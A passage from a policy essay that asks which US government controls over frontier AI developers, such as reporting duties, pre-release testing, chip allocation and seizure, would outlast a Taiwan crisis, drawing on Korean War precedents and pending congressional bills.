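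The premise is therefore strongest for export limits, release limits and security rules, which officials can impose quickly under existing laws. It is weaker for computing capacity, because the government may be able to buy what it needs. There is almost no case for it on ownership, because holding shares in OpenAI would not help break a six-week blockade.

### Would the controls last for the same reasons?

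The Korean War powers that lasted mostly placed little visible burden on voters, and an agency wanted to keep them. AI controls may be more noticeable. When Anthropic shut off Fable 5, its customers noticed immediately. AI developers also bear most of the burden of a restriction, while the benefits are spread across the country. Manufacturers were in the same position with price ceilings in 1953, and they got the ceilings removed.

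But a visible control is in danger only if voters dislike it, and many Americans seem to want more control over AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, an issue of the newsletter Transformer, report a poll in which voters wanted the next president to back a slowdown in AI. Price ceilings had lost voters' support by 1953. Large developers may also accept rules that small competitors would find harder to follow.

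The export control law also has no end date, and its wording is broad enough that officials could apply it to a chatbot. The premise is about right for export controls and security rules, but probably wrong for anything that leaves thousands of businesses short of chips.

### How AI differs from steel and tanks

In 1950 the government mostly wanted control of metal and machinery, which it could hold in reserve. An AI developer's most valuable assets are its researchers' skills and its model weights. The government cannot stockpile skills, and anyone with access to the weights can copy them. A company lost the use of a stamping press if the Army took it in 1951, but if the military copied Claude's weights, Anthropic would still have them and could no longer decide who used them.

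Priority ratings, allocation and other powers designed for scarce goods suit chips and data centers much better than models. For models, the main questions are who may see the files and who may use them. The closest precedent from the Korean War is the Invention Secrecy Act, which is still in use.

There are also far fewer companies to control, perhaps 15 instead of the many thousands under price and metal controls in 1951. Officials can deal with so few informally, as they did when they asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. Informal control is easy to keep because it needs few staff and no vote in Congress, but a new president can drop it just as easily. These companies can also afford to resist. Anthropic fought the Pentagon in two courts at once, which a small parts maker could hardly have done in 1951.

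The government depends heavily on the companies' employees. A steel mill that lent its president to the government in 1951 could keep making steel, but an AI developer that lost most of its leading researchers would probably build a much worse next model. The Cairo Review warns that a nationalized Chinese developer could fall behind this way even with privileged access to state computing capacity. The risk is at least as great in the United States, where researchers can leave for a competitor or quit.

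Some AI company staff are open to government control, however. IFP, a think tank, reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the government to build the capacity to "pace" the automation of AI research through international coordination. Many of them might accept government limits on dangerous research but still refuse to retrain a model for the military. A government that wanted their cooperation in a crisis would have good reason to limit itself to contracts and safety rules.

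AI also changes much faster than steelmaking did. A machine tool stayed useful for years, but a leading AI model can be out of date within a year, so a restriction on one model soon stops mattering. Rules based on fixed numbers also become outdated. The U.S. Senate's pending *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* uses the same computing threshold as Biden's 2023 order, and Congress would have to approve any change. Rapid change weakens individual orders more than the powers behind them, because an official with broad authority over "advanced AI" could restrict a new model every year.

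Nothing in the 1950s resembled an open-weight model. Once a company has published a model's weights, people in any country can copy the file, and no order to the company can recall those copies. Each new American restriction also gives customers a reason to switch to open models, particularly Chinese ones, as the Cairo Review points out. That would put pressure on officials to lift the restriction. Open weights do give a government more control over its own use of AI, because a government that holds the file does not depend on a supplier. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that open weights therefore increase state control, but holding a copy does not help a government control anyone else's use of AI.

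American allies would also press for access. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on export controls for frontier AI, observes that allied defenders need the same hacking abilities that justify restricting a model. A long restriction would therefore weaken countries whose help Washington wanted over Taiwan.

### Controls that are growing without a war

The biggest difference is that the United States had dismantled most of its economic controls before June 1950, whereas its controls on AI are already growing. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron 2026) describes the June order as a sharp change of policy. In early October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include the vice president and the treasury secretary, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence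 Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter 2026). Outside safety audits were part of a voluntary accord in September, but Hashim and colleagues report that by early December the force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside auditors.

Barnett and Scher (2025) expected something like this in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They doubted that light regulation could last once AI became important to armies and economies. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks advanced AI could cause human extinction.

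This makes it much harder to say what a crisis causes. Suppose Congress would have required licenses for frontier models in 2030 without a crisis, but a blockade leads it to do so in 2028. In 2033 the license system would look like a product of the blockade, although the blockade only brought it forward by two years. Compared with a world without the crisis, the ratchet effect would have disappeared by 2030.

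### Is there a plan waiting for a crisis?

When the Korean War began, NSC-68 already had the support of senior defense officials, and a committee was working out its cost. If a similar plan for AI existed, a Taiwan crisis could lead to a much larger response than the crisis required.

President Biden did not need a crisis to sign his October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security. Officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) that early Cold War strategy papers directly inspired it, and CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* gives NSC-68 as an example of those papers.

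The same year, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a proposal closer to the Korean precedent. It called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first and recommended that the Pentagon give AI supplies the top priority rating, DX. That would apply a tool of the Korean mobilization directly to AI, but the recommendation had no detailed program or budget.

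Congress has several more specific proposals:

- **The Hawley-Blumenthal bill.** Two senators, a Republican and a Democrat, introduced this bill in September 2025. According to the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), developers would have to hand over model weights on request or pay at least $1 million a day. The Energy Department would also prepare options, "including potential nationalization", in case superintelligence seemed likely. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.
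- **The "kill switch" bill.** The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026).
- **The SAFE AI Act.** This bipartisan House draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the commerce secretary block a release. The secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other rules would start 18 months later.
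- **The MONITOR and FRONTIER acts.** Both would let the government block dangerous models after independent organizations had checked them. MONITOR would require approval before each release.

Political support for such powers has grown quickly. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that a Senate draft in September combined a power to block models with a plan to override state AI laws. By December, Hashim and colleagues found that SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER would all leave stronger state laws in place. Despite this support, none of the 11 bills covered in Saxena's (2026) *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* had reached the House floor by mid-September.

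The executive branch has less to show in public. The defense law of December 2025 created an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee in the Pentagon, which must report to Congress by 31 January 2027, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). The committee's duties end that December. In November 2025, CNAS (2025) urged the government to prepare for AI emergencies so that it could act faster, and to plan for compulsory testing in case voluntary testing failed. These recommendations imply that CNAS did not think adequate plans existed.

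No public document has both the detail and the high-level backing that NSC-68 had by June 1950. That is weak evidence about secret plans, since NSC-68 itself stayed classified for 25 years. But Congress doesn't need a grand strategy to act in a crisis. It can pass existing text, as it did in 1950. In a Taiwan crisis it would have the SAFE and MONITOR drafts, which their sponsors wrote to stop dangerous models, not to help fight China. The crisis might therefore leave behind a safety regulator with emergency powers rather than a new mobilization agency.

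### Soft nationalization and its critics

Many people who study the question expect *soft nationalization*, in which the government gains influence over AI companies through many separate measures without buying or seizing them. The idea developed among AI safety researchers, who argue that a full takeover would be slow and very expensive, and could make the United States lose its lead. They think a mix of reporting rules, security requirements, contracts and limits on customers would give the government most of what it wanted.

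An essay in the Cairo Review describes soft nationalization as "already underway" and predicts that it will advance more through improvised responses to crises than through legislation. Its main example is the government's response to the AI model Fable 5. Amazon's cloud business reportedly warned officials that users could bypass the model's safeguards, and several agencies then worked out a response without a settled procedure. The essay predicts that AI developers will end up much like defense contractors.

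This fits the outcome of the Korean War mobilization, when the government dropped its power to requisition factories but kept buying from private companies under priority rules. But the theory is hard to refute, because almost any new rule can count as a step toward soft nationalization. It also tends to leave out steps in the other direction. Trump revoked Biden's reporting order, his administration dropped export limits on model weights, and the restriction on Fable 5 lasted 18 days.

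A few people expect or want much more government control. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers a single project under direct government control and suggests that the Defense Production Act might allow it. That looks doubtful without a requisition power. On the left, Ackerman wants the government to take over AI companies without rescuing their owners (*No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, 2026). His argument doesn't depend on a foreign crisis. He considers the companies dangerous and objects to how closely they already work with the security agencies.

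Adam Thierer rejects both hard and soft forms of control in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that people learn which technologies work through competition, and that a government with shares in AI companies would end up choosing the winners. He would address AI's harms with broad taxes and rules that apply to every industry. His warning about shares is convincing because they would create a conflict of interest. His argument is weaker against temporary limits on a model that can break into power grids, since competition alone would not stop a company from releasing it.

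The Trump administration's statements are often closer to Thierer's views than its actions are. At the signing of the September accord, Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Three months earlier, the administration had barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models. Since it did that in peacetime despite disliking regulation, its general views are a poor guide to what it would do during a blockade.

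### Which controls would last

In the table, a control counts as lasting if it still binds companies five years after the acute phase of the crisis. Any five-year period includes a presidential inauguration and at least two congressional elections, so opponents would have had several chances to end the control. A control that lasts might have been introduced even without the crisis.

The predictions about allocation and seizure are the safest, because the United States has ended both after earlier crises. The prediction about government shares is little better than a guess. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Treasury sold its shares in General Motors and the insurer AIG within about five years, but supporters of a public wealth fund would want the government to keep its shares in AI developers.

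| Control imposed or extended in the crisis | Would it last? | Main reason | What would refute the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal duty to report on models | Yes | It costs little, and states already require reports | Congress or the president ends the duty without replacing it |
| Government testing before release | Yes | Agencies would use it for every major model | Leading developers release new models untested, with no penalty |
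| Ban on releasing a particular model | No | Newer models overtake it, and users want access | The ban still applies to the same model |
| Power to block future releases | Yes | Export law has no end date, and Congress has bills ready | Congress or the courts remove the power |
| Wider limits on chip exports | Probably | American buyers benefit, and the rivalry with China continues | Exporters are back under the pre-crisis rules |
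| Priority for military computing orders | Yes | The Pentagon already uses ratings routinely | The Pentagon stops rating computing orders, or Congress lets the power lapse for good |
| Allocation of chips among companies | No | Many businesses would notice the cost, and no agency needs it in normal times | Officials still divide up chips after supply recovers |
| Security rules for staff and model files | Yes | Intelligence agencies want them, and large developers can afford them | Developers again set their own rules for unclassified work |
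| Government shares in AI developers | Uncertain, perhaps slightly more likely than not | Shares have no expiry date | The government sells most of them |
| Seizure of a developer or its data centers | No | Owners would sue, and key staff could leave | The government still runs the company or the site |
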